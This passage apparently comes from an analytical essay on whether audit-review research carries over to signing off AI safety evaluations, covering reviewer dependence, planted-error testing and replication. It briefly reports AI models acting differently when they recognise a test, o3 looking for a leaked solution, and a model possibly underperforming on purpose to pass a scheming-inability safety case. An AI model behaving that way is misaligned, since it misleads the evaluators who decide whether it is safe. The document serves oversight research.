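Developers can also move their deadlines, which audit firms can seldom do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a first release to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, with general release planned for the following weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports that the company was keeping its largest planned run of one type of training on hold. But a self-imposed deadline may still feel fixed to testers, especially if a competitor is about to launch. There is no public information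 on how many days testers usually get or whether short testing has led anyone to miss a danger.

### How well do the experiments describe real audits?

The findings must hold for auditing before they can carry over to AI developers, and the research is thin. For their 2026 systematic review, Cameran and colleagues searched leading accounting journals and some management journals and found 79 papers on audit teams published from 1999 to 2023. Of these, 35 were experiments, and only seven dealt with technology.

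The papers also rarely build on each other. Cameran and colleagues found 225 of 3,081 possible citations between them, or about 7%, so on average each paper cites fewer than three of the others. The most cited one, the 2003 experiment on the form of justification memos, is cited by about 15. These low counts suggest that some results have lasted because few people retested them, though they don't prove that nobody repeated the experiments.

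The review can't be used to judge how reliable the older results are, because it leaves out everything before 1999, including the 1985 comparisons of managers with pairs of seniors and the first studies of mechanical and conceptual errors. Its search also required words such as "team" or "group", so it may have missed later papers on workpaper review that don't use them.

Field studies in the review give mixed support for combining different kinds of reviewer. He and colleagues (2021) found that audits were better when the auditors who signed them differed more in background, education and skills. Cameran and colleagues (2018) found that audits were better when more of the leading auditors shared an educational background. Neither study examined what reviewers catch, but their conflicting results are a reason not to assume that the laboratory result on mixed pairs holds generally.

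If journals prefer significant results, the effects they publish from small studies will on average be too large. Suppose a change in review improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations, and researchers test it on two groups of 25 auditors. They have only about a one-in-six chance of a statistically significant result. To get one, they would have to observe a difference of at least 0.57 standard deviations, almost twice the real effect.

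Several experiments also recruited from a single firm, whose training and templates may have shaped the results. The best-supported finding is that meeting in person works better than electronic review, but much of the evidence for it comes from one overlapping group of researchers. A separate team did find something similar.

Invented clients also remove some of the pressure of a real audit, because reviewers have no fee to protect and no angry finance director to face.

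Experimental files seeded with errors contain far more errors than most real files, which probably makes reviewers look better than they are. Suppose a reviewer questions half of all wrong conclusions and a tenth of sound ones. If half of the conclusions in an experimental file are wrong, 83% of the reviewer's questions uncover a real error. If only 2% are wrong, as might be true of a well-run audit, only 9% do. A reviewer whose questions are nearly always unnecessary has a reason to ask fewer, and will then catch fewer errors than the experiment suggested.

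The studies' age matters most for findings about tools and communication, including those on electronic review. It matters less for findings such as the influence of a supervisor's opinion, which depends on habits of thought that software has probably not changed. Overall, these weaknesses make the percentages less reliable, but affect the direction of the effects less.

### What auditors have that AI evaluators mostly lack

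Some mistakes in AI evaluations would look familiar to an audit reviewer. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which is a mechanical error.

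METR also found conceptual errors. The survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the conclusion, but it relied on other evidence, such as its own evaluations. This is like an audit reviewer agreeing with a figure but finding that the workpaper does not support it.

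The people who should catch such errors may know the tests less well than audit managers do, though. A manager has usually done the test that the staff auditor is writing up, but if researchers invented an evaluation this year, nobody in the company's leadership ran it as a junior. A member of the Safety Advisory Group may know a great deal about biology or security but little about the software that runs the test. General seniority did not help auditors much when they reviewed work outside their own industry.

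Auditors can also compare a file with settled standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but a standard for working conditions does not establish how much evidence is enough to call a model safe.

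Without such a standard, two careful teams can disagree about what the evidence means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody had misread a number, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

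Audit tests also tend to stay useful for longer than AI safety evaluations. A search for unrecorded liabilities works much the same way every year, but an evaluation can stop being informative once models become more capable or start to recognise it as a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that awareness of being evaluated affects how models behave, whereas an invoice doesn't change when an auditor reads it. Auditors do face clients who hide fraud, but the seeded errors in the review experiments were mostly honest mistakes.

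Legal liability may matter less to whether the findings carry over than one would expect, because preparers in the accountability experiments answered mainly to a supervisor who could affect their careers, and AI researchers have supervisors too. An audit partner who signs a bad opinion may have to answer to regulators and to the client's investors. AI developers have newer legal duties, including under a California transparency law and the European Union's AI Act.

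Auditing and AI evaluation differ more in outside inspection. The PCAOB can inspect an audit firm without its consent, while much outside assessment of AI still depends on the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

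The assessors' independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic also pays Accenture to evaluate it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Audit clients pay their auditors too, but under legal rules on independence. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

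AI evaluators may be better off than auditors in one respect, because the right answer can emerge sooner. An auditor cannot recount last December's inventory, but an evaluator can often run a better test on the same model, as long as the developer has kept it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for risk assessments. This feedback is weakest for rare catastrophes, because a year without one is to be expected whether or not the evaluation was sound.

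### Which findings should transfer

An audit finding should carry over if its likely cause is also present at an AI developer. The table applies that test to the main results. Its entries are judgments about causes, because researchers have not measured most of these effects among AI evaluators.

| Audit finding | Prospect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss many errors, and a second reviewer catches some of them | Likely to transfer | Managers outside auditing also missed over half of the errors in the documents they reviewed |
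| People who learn a superior's view early read the evidence in its favour | Likely to transfer | The effect does not depend on accounting |
| Auditors overestimate what colleagues know or will catch | Likely to transfer | Evaluators also seldom learn which errors their colleagues missed |
| People pursue a warning sign less often when they inherited the test | Likely to transfer | Evaluators often reuse tests and software that others wrote |
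| Managers catch conceptual errors and juniors mechanical ones | Needs a missing condition | Managers must have learned the work on the way up |
| Reviewers discount a slanted memo | Needs a missing condition | They must know what evidence a complete memo would contain |
| Busy reviewers still meet preparers in person when the risk is high | Needs a missing condition | The ratings must identify the risky files |
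| Conceptual errors do more harm than mechanical ones | Could reverse | One software fault can change every result in an evaluation |
| Preparers become more cautious when they expect review | Could reverse | The safest answer for the preparer may be that the model is ready |

Mechanical errors can be more serious in AI safety evaluations than in audits, where researchers commonly assume they are the less serious kind. A wrong sum in one workpaper usually affects one account. But if faulty test software cuts a model off before it can finish each task and records every interrupted attempt as a failure, a dangerous model will look harmless on every task, even though the evaluators' reasoning is sound. A developer that left such details to juniors and told senior reviewers to concentrate on the argument could miss the most important error in the file.

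The effect of rank could reverse in AI safety evaluations for a similar reason. In auditing, the ability to notice that a test cannot support its conclusion tends to come with promotion, but in an AI evaluation the person most likely to notice may be the junior researcher who has spent a month reading the model's transcripts.

The effect on caution depends on whom the preparer fears disappointing. Suppose a missed danger would cost the preparer *M* in reputation and career, and a false alarm would cost *F*. A preparer who thinks only of these costs should raise a concern if the chance of a real danger is above

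F / (F + M).

Suppose that, for an auditor, missing a problem is nine times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. It then makes sense to ask whenever the chance of a problem is above 10%. At an AI developer, a false alarm might delay a launch that the whole company is waiting for, while a missed danger might not come to light for years, if ever. If the two errors are equally bad for the preparer, the threshold rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why accountability can push people in opposite directions. Review matters to the preparer's career in both settings, and it strengthens whichever fear is already greater, whether of missing a problem or of raising a false alarm.

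In the audit experiments, auditors shifted their judgments towards what they knew their reviewer preferred, and those with a trusting manager found the client's explanation more plausible. An evaluator who knows that the company's leaders want to release a model may respond in the same way, at least where the evidence is open to interpretation. Leaders who visibly reward people for finding problems could have the opposite effect.

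### The case for borrowing, and the case against

The best argument for applying the audit findings to sign-offs on AI safety evaluations is that the two tasks are similar and the alternatives are poor. Developers have to decide who reviews what, and without the experiments on auditors they would have to rely on intuition.

Developers are already borrowing from older industries. Anthropic has drawn a comparison with bank examiners, and it and other companies have signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured arguments about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power, though the company concedes that making them as rigorous will be hard.

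The main argument against applying the audit findings to AI safety evaluations is that auditing research studies whether reviewers find errors in a known test. An AI developer's worst mistake may be omitting a test that nobody thought to run, and no reviewer can find that omission by tracing figures through a file. Experiments on how auditors generate explanations are more relevant, but there are few of them, and their cases came from a field with a long record of past failures.

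Borrowing from auditing can also make a sign-off process look more reliable than it is, because "audit" suggests independence, common standards and penalties for bad work. A chain of signatures without these may reassure the public, and the people signing, more than it should. Gyges makes this objection to the comparison with bank supervision, since Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

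This objection is a stronger reason to avoid the vocabulary of auditing than to disregard the experiments. A developer need not claim that its sign-offs are audits to learn from the finding that hearing a superior's opinion early influences how people interpret the evidence. But it would be unwise to borrow a detection rate, because nothing in the audit literature supports a statement such as "two reviewers will catch 75% of the errors in this evaluation".

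No published experiment seems to have given AI safety reviewers an evaluation with seeded errors and counted how many they found. In a related study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from other AI systems. The average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. But participants often accepted the AI systems' assessments and draft reports with few changes.

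That resembles over-reliance, but Park and colleagues did not plant errors in the drafts, so accepting a draft may often have been the right decision. They also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such reports. The practitioners wanted to know what the tests had covered, whether they could reproduce a successful attack after a fix, and how well the auditing AI systems worked.

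## What do the findings imply for the design of AI safety sign-offs?

An AI developer would probably gain more from making its existing sign-offs independent of each other than from adding another signature. Where a wrong conclusion could do serious harm, a second team should also repeat the evaluation, because reviewers can judge only the evidence that the first team collected. Nobody has tested these ideas, or any other sign-off design drawn from the audit research, on AI safety evaluations. They are all inferences from auditing and other fields where people check each other's work, such as medicine and forensic science.

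### One evaluation and three sign-offs

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into computer networks. The tester, who is the preparer, sets up 40 practice networks and gives the model five attempts at each, for 200 runs in total. Under company policy, the model counts as lacking the ability if it succeeds in fewer than 20% of runs. The tester reports 9 successes, or 4.5%, and concludes that the model lacks the ability.

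The file contains two errors. The mechanical error is in the scoring script, which cannot read very long logs and so drops 11 successful runs. The true count is 20 successes, or 10%. The conceptual error is that the test was too limited to show that the model can't do the task. The model had only 30 minutes per run and none of the standard hacking tools that an attacker would give it. With those tools and a full day, it would have succeeded in 35% of runs.

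Correcting the script would not change the conclusion, since 10% is still below the limit. A reviewer who finds the error may even become more confident in the file after seeing that it made no difference.

If a fellow researcher, the head of testing and an executive sign off on an evaluation in turn, and each independently catches half of the errors that reach them, together they catch 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). If the first still catches half but the second and third each catch only 10% of what is left, the total is 59.5%. When an evaluation contains two errors, and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the other, at least one survives all three reviews about 23% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second.

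Later reviewers could plausibly do that badly, because the head of testing knows a colleague has already approved the file, and the executive may read only a one-page summary that gives the 4.5% figure.

Nuclear engineers have formulas for this problem. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe a 1983 handbook that sets out how much one human failure raises the chance of the next. Applied to review, suppose a reviewer working independently would miss a share *k* of errors. If the degree of dependence on the previous reviewer is *a*, the share they miss of the errors that got past that reviewer is

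a + (1 − a)k.

The table uses *k* = 50% for all three reviewers. The handbook's levels are 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%. The 80% row matches the case in which later reviewers catch only a tenth of what is left.

| Degree of dependence | Share the next reviewer misses | Caught after three sign-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 86.2% |
| 14.3% | 57.1% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 75% | 71.9% |
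| 80% | 90% | 59.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

The handbook's levels never had an empirical basis. When Yang and Park estimated dependence from students operating a simulated reactor, their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate was based on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the students were carrying out steps in a procedure, not reviewing anyone's work. The formula is useful for seeing how much dependence matters, but it can't predict how much dependence there will be in a developer's sign-offs.

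Adding a fourth reviewer who also catches 10% of what is left raises the total caught from 59.5% to 63.6%. If the developer instead gets the second and third reviewers to each catch 30% of what reaches them, the total rises to 75.5% with no extra signature.

### Six changes a developer could make

| Change | Finding behind it | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose reviewers with different knowledge, and have each read the whole file | Auditors of different ranks notice different errors, and specialised reviewers did worse | Several experiments on rank, but apparently only one on specialising | Several people read the same pages |
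| Record a judgment before seeing the conclusion | People who see an earlier judgment tend to follow it | Good on the tendency, thin on the remedy | Someone must prepare the file in stages |
| Keep approvers' preferences from preparers | Auditors moved towards a view they knew their reviewer held | Several experiments, some with small groups | Preparers lose some guidance |
| Question the preparer live when the risk is high | Auditors who expected a meeting did better work | The best supported of the six | Slower work and more senior time |
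| Protect time for review | Time pressure makes preparers less thorough | Weak for reviewers | Later launches |
| Plant errors to measure detection | Reviewers are overconfident and rarely learn what they missed | Other fields show that it is practical, not that it improves review | Building realistic files |

### Different knowledge, the same file

In the invented case, a software engineer might notice that the logs and the results table show different numbers of successes. A security specialist might know that 30 minutes is too short for a serious attack. Seniority alone doesn't guarantee that a reviewer would catch either problem, so the developer should choose reviewers by what they know, as Owhoso and colleagues' results on industry knowledge suggest.

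Giving the engineer only the script and the specialist only the argument risks losing a clue to the conceptual error. The 11 dropped runs were the longest ones, and if many successes came near the end of the 30 minutes, more time would probably have produced more of them. An engineer who checks only the script will repair it and stop. Losing clues like this may be one reason the specialised reviewers studied by Bamber and Ramsay did worse.

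The whole file has to include the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a test of web agents that had to follow a policy on safe actions. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully, which a success rate alone would not reveal. In another example, OpenAI's o3 model failed a coding task after looking for a leaked solution. A reviewer who saw only the failure might conclude that the model had tried honestly and found the task too hard.

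Reading 200 logs would take a long time, but a sample may be enough to reveal a fault that affects many runs. Suppose in a quarter of the failed runs, the model was still making progress when its time ran out. A reviewer who reads the logs of ten randomly chosen failed runs has a 94% chance of seeing at least one such run (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Sampling is much less useful for finding a fault that affects only a few runs.

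### A judgment before the conclusion

In hospitals, the second check of a medication is often not independent of the first. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

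Breast cancer screening provides a much larger sample. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analysed the records of 1,119,191 women in England. Two people read each woman's mammograms. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second was more likely to agree if they could see that decision. Hiding the first reader's decision lowered the odds of a recall by about 8%, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. Among recalled women, 22.1% had cancer when the first decision was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible.

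Independence therefore helped mainly by preventing false alarms. The developer in the invented case has the opposite worry, that a second reviewer will follow a reassuring conclusion. The study supports the idea that reviewers follow each other, but it gives little reason to expect that a second reviewer will find more missed dangers if the first reviewer's conclusion is hidden.

*The effects of group affiliation and expectation formation on judgment skepticism*, an accounting dissertation, tests a procedure closer to what a developer might use. People who formed their own expectation before seeing earlier judgments disagreed with those judgments more, although they were no more or less confident. More disagreement is useful only if the earlier judgment is wrong often enough to justify the extra discussion.

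A developer could release the file to reviewers in stages. Reviewers would first see only the design of the test and write down the result they would expect if the model had the ability. They would then see the logs and scores, and finally the tester's conclusion. The first stage is the most valuable here, because the conceptual error is visible before anyone runs the test.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability. With 30 minutes and no tools, a capable model would score below the limit 90% of the time, and an incapable one 99% of the time. A low score would then lower the reviewer's estimate only from 30% to 28%. If a fair test would give a capable model a low score only 10% of the time, the same result would lower the estimate to 4%.

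*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asked the same kind of question about Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the company's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They also noted that it was unclear which tools and accumulated context the model would have once deployed.

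Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ideally form their own view of an argument's weakest parts before reading the developer's, first individually and then as a group. They partly did this themselves, but had no comparison group to show whether it helped. Their full review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. One reviewer might take an hour to predict the result from the test design.

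### What approvers say, what they ask and when

The executive might tell the team before testing starts that the model will surely pass. The tester then has to decide whether 30 minutes per run is enough. No rule specifies this, and auditors moved towards their reviewer's known opinion on tasks with this much room for judgment. The executive can still guide the team by specifying which dangers matter and how much evidence the decision needs.

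Even if approvers don't say which result they hope for on a particular test, evaluators will know that the company wants to launch its product, so the developer should also fix the time limit, the tools and the threshold in writing before the first run. That would make it harder to adjust the test to get the hoped-for result, but it would also preserve a bad design unless someone reviewed the plan first.

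Live questioning has the strongest audit evidence. Brazel and colleagues and Agoglia and colleagues both found that it improves the work before the review begins, which is its main attraction. The head of testing should therefore announce the meeting before the runs start. A tester who expects to be asked what the model would have done with another hour has a reason to try a few longer runs.

Developers can't hold such a meeting for every test. They should choose which tests get one by how much harm a wrong conclusion would cause, not by how reassuring the result looks. In the invented case, the 4.5% score looks safe because of the two errors, so a rule that reserved meetings for high scores would miss this file.

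Protected review time has weaker experimental support, so the case for it is partly practical. If the executive receives the file the evening before launch and spots the missing tools, there is no time to repeat day-long runs. The protected period must therefore be long enough to read the file and repeat the test. One possible rule would delay the launch by a day for every day the file is late. This would discourage late files, but it might also encourage testers to hand in thin ones on time.

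### Planted errors as a measure

A developer can't tell from its signed files whether its reviewers catch 87.5% of errors or 59.5%. The reviewers can't tell either, since *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* found that auditors were overconfident in their own judgments about errors. Somebody outside the chain of approval can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in some files and counting how many the reviewers find.

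The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has run a similar programme since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the centre's quality division submitted 973 invented cases over about three years. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. The quality division is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to executive management. Disguising the tests matters because laboratories in a 1977 study made more errors on samples that looked like routine work than on samples they knew were tests.

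A developer also needs sound files among the flawed ones, to count false alarms. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose scoring both with a standard measure from psychology:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who questions 50% of flawed files and 5% of sound ones scores 1.64. A second reviewer who questions 80% of flawed files and 40% of sound ones scores 1.09. The second reviewer catches more flawed files but is worse at telling them from sound ones.

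Scoring individual reviewers reliably takes many files. By Gan and Gan's calculation, 100 flawed and 100 sound cases give a standard error of about 0.25 for someone like the first reviewer, which is too large to reliably separate the two reviewers. Airports have a similar problem when they score screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data and using a large, representative set of images.

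Scoring the whole chain of sign-offs is more realistic. If a developer plants 40 errors over a year, a chain that catches 87.5% will find about 35, and one that catches 59.5% will find about 24. Luck is unlikely to produce a gap that large. The developer could also record who found each error first, which would show whether later sign-offs catch errors that earlier ones missed.

Anyone who plants errors to test AI safety reviewers must decide in advance what counts as catching one. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 planted cases at the Houston laboratory, which aimed to make them about 5% of the firearms section's monthly output. Examiners never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match. But of the comparisons with a known answer, they called 40.3% inconclusive. The figure was 74% when the items came from different guns. The laboratory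 accepted these answers because some of the evidence was deliberately poor.

A safety reviewer could get a similarly perfect record by writing "needs more testing" on every file. A stricter measure would count an error as caught only if the reviewer identifies what is wrong, for instance that successful runs are missing from the table.

Gan and Gan suggest several errors to plant in AI-generated research, such as test data that leaked into training or a reversed sign. Conceptual errors take more work to plant, because the whole test has to look reasonable and still fail to support its conclusion. A developer that plants whatever is easiest will mostly measure how well its reviewers catch mechanical errors. It also can't plant kinds of mistakes nobody has thought of. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares such tests to calibrating an instrument. Failing undermines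 any claim to accurate work in the field, though passing doesn't guarantee it.

If an AI system also checks the files, the developer should sometimes test its reviewers without the AI, to see whether their own skills have declined. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so lost skill is only one possible explanation.

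A planted error could also affect a real launch decision, so someone has to keep a list of the altered files and withdraw each one before anybody acts on it. The company should tell staff that it plants errors, but not where, or the first one they find may look like a trap.

### Hidden names or familiar colleagues

If the tester in the invented case has an excellent reputation, a head of testing who knows who wrote the file may assume that the 30-minute limit had a good reason. But if the two have worked together, the head may also know that this tester tends to set short limits, and check the limit first. In the audit experiments, too, knowing the preparer misled some reviewers and helped others.

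The Houston laboratory's firearms section gets some of both benefits from a procedure it calls blind verification. A second examiner studies the same evidence without seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusions. Once both have finished, a manager compares their results, and the examiners then discuss them. An AI developer could do the same with the logs, and reveal the tester's name when the discussion starts. In a team of five, everyone will guess the name anyway, so hiding the tester's conclusion is probably more useful than hiding the name.

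Another problem in small teams is that the person who reviews a file today may need the tester's approval next month. *Reciprocity in Peer Assessments* (Li, Louis and colleagues, 2024) found in an online experiment that people who reviewed each other inflated their ratings more than people in one-way reviews. Three researchers could avoid direct exchanges by reviewing in a circle, so that nobody reviews their own reviewer. This adds no work, but nobody has tested it on safety evaluations, and a close-knit team may still trade favours indirectly.

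### More signatures, less responsibility

Another reviewer can find something new only if they actually check the work. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes a rule that two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. The second check had become largely for show. Some nurses saw no point in it for familiar drugs, and one explained that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Nurses also lacked the staff and time to do the check properly.

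Extra signatures can even make a process worse. Suppose two reviewers each independently catch 50% of errors, so that together they catch 75%. The developer adds a third, and all three check a little less carefully because they expect the others to find anything serious. If each now catches less than 37%, the three together catch fewer errors than the original two did (1 − 0.63³ ≈ 75%).

An independent second review, however, can be well worth having. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a first reader of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. A second reader, who worked without seeing the first one's decisions, found another 82, or 13% more. The second reader also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer, between six and seven for each extra cancer found. A developer that adds an independent reviewer should likewise expect more false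 alarms, and needs people with time to investigate them.

One way to limit diluted responsibility is to have each person sign a different statement, so that each signature covers something nobody else has vouched for. In the invented case, the researcher could confirm that they recounted the successes from the logs. The head of testing could confirm that a capable model would probably have passed this test, and the executive could confirm that the remaining risk is acceptable.

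This partly conflicts with the advice against specialised review, because people may look only for what their statement covers. The developer could reduce that risk by asking everyone to report any other problem they notice. None of the audit experiments tested this combination.

### Another sign-off or a repeat of the evaluation

Unlike a further sign-off, which adds another opinion on the same evidence, having a second team repeat the evaluation produces new evidence. What that team can find depends on how much of the original work it reuses.

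| Further check | Would it find the script error? | Would it find that the model had too little help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off based on the summary | No | Only if the summary gives the test conditions |
| Sign-off based on the full file and logs | Possibly | Possibly |
| New runs with the same script and conditions | Probably not | No |
| New script applied to the old logs | Very likely | No |
| New runs with a new script but the same conditions | Probably | No |
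| New evaluation designed from the question alone | It would avoid the error | Probably, if the team gives the model more help |

The third row is misleading because a second team that borrows the script and the 30-minute limit will get roughly 4.5% again, leaving the developer with two matching results that are both wrong. Even with a correct script, the same conditions would give about 10% and appear to confirm that the model lacks the ability. The second team should therefore start from the question of whether the model can break into networks, and see the first team's design only afterwards.

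Rescoring the old logs takes little work and gives a clear answer, because two correct scripts should count exactly the same number of successful runs. New runs will differ somewhat by chance. With 200 separate runs and a true success rate of 10%, chance alone would typically move the result by about two percentage points.

If two teams get 10% and 35%, the developer should not average the figures, because they are not estimates of the same quantity. The 35% shows what the model can do with better help, and the 10% doesn't contradict it. Results like these depend heavily on the help available, as they did in the shopping-assistant study by Park and colleagues.

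Two teams can still make the same mistake. Both might rely on the same faulty practice networks, or test a model that deliberately performs badly whenever it recognises a test. Barrett and colleagues raised the second possibility about DeepMind's argument, which included no proof that the model had not held back. Repeating the evaluation would not show whether it had, but a reviewer might at least ask.

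Repeating an evaluation is also far more expensive than signing off on it, because it takes skilled testers and computing time. The second team also needs access to a model that the company may want to keep secret. This may be why developers are slow to promise replication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework did not explicitly commit the company to having outsiders replicate its evaluations, unless its Safety Advisory Group asked for this as part of a deeper assessment.

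For most evaluations, a developer could rescore the logs with a second script and have one reviewer judge the design before the test begins. In the invented case, these two steps would probably catch both errors and cost much less than a full repeat. The developer could save full repeats for conclusions that would, on their own, allow it to release a model without strong safeguards, plus a few others chosen at random so that testers never know which results someone will try to reproduce.
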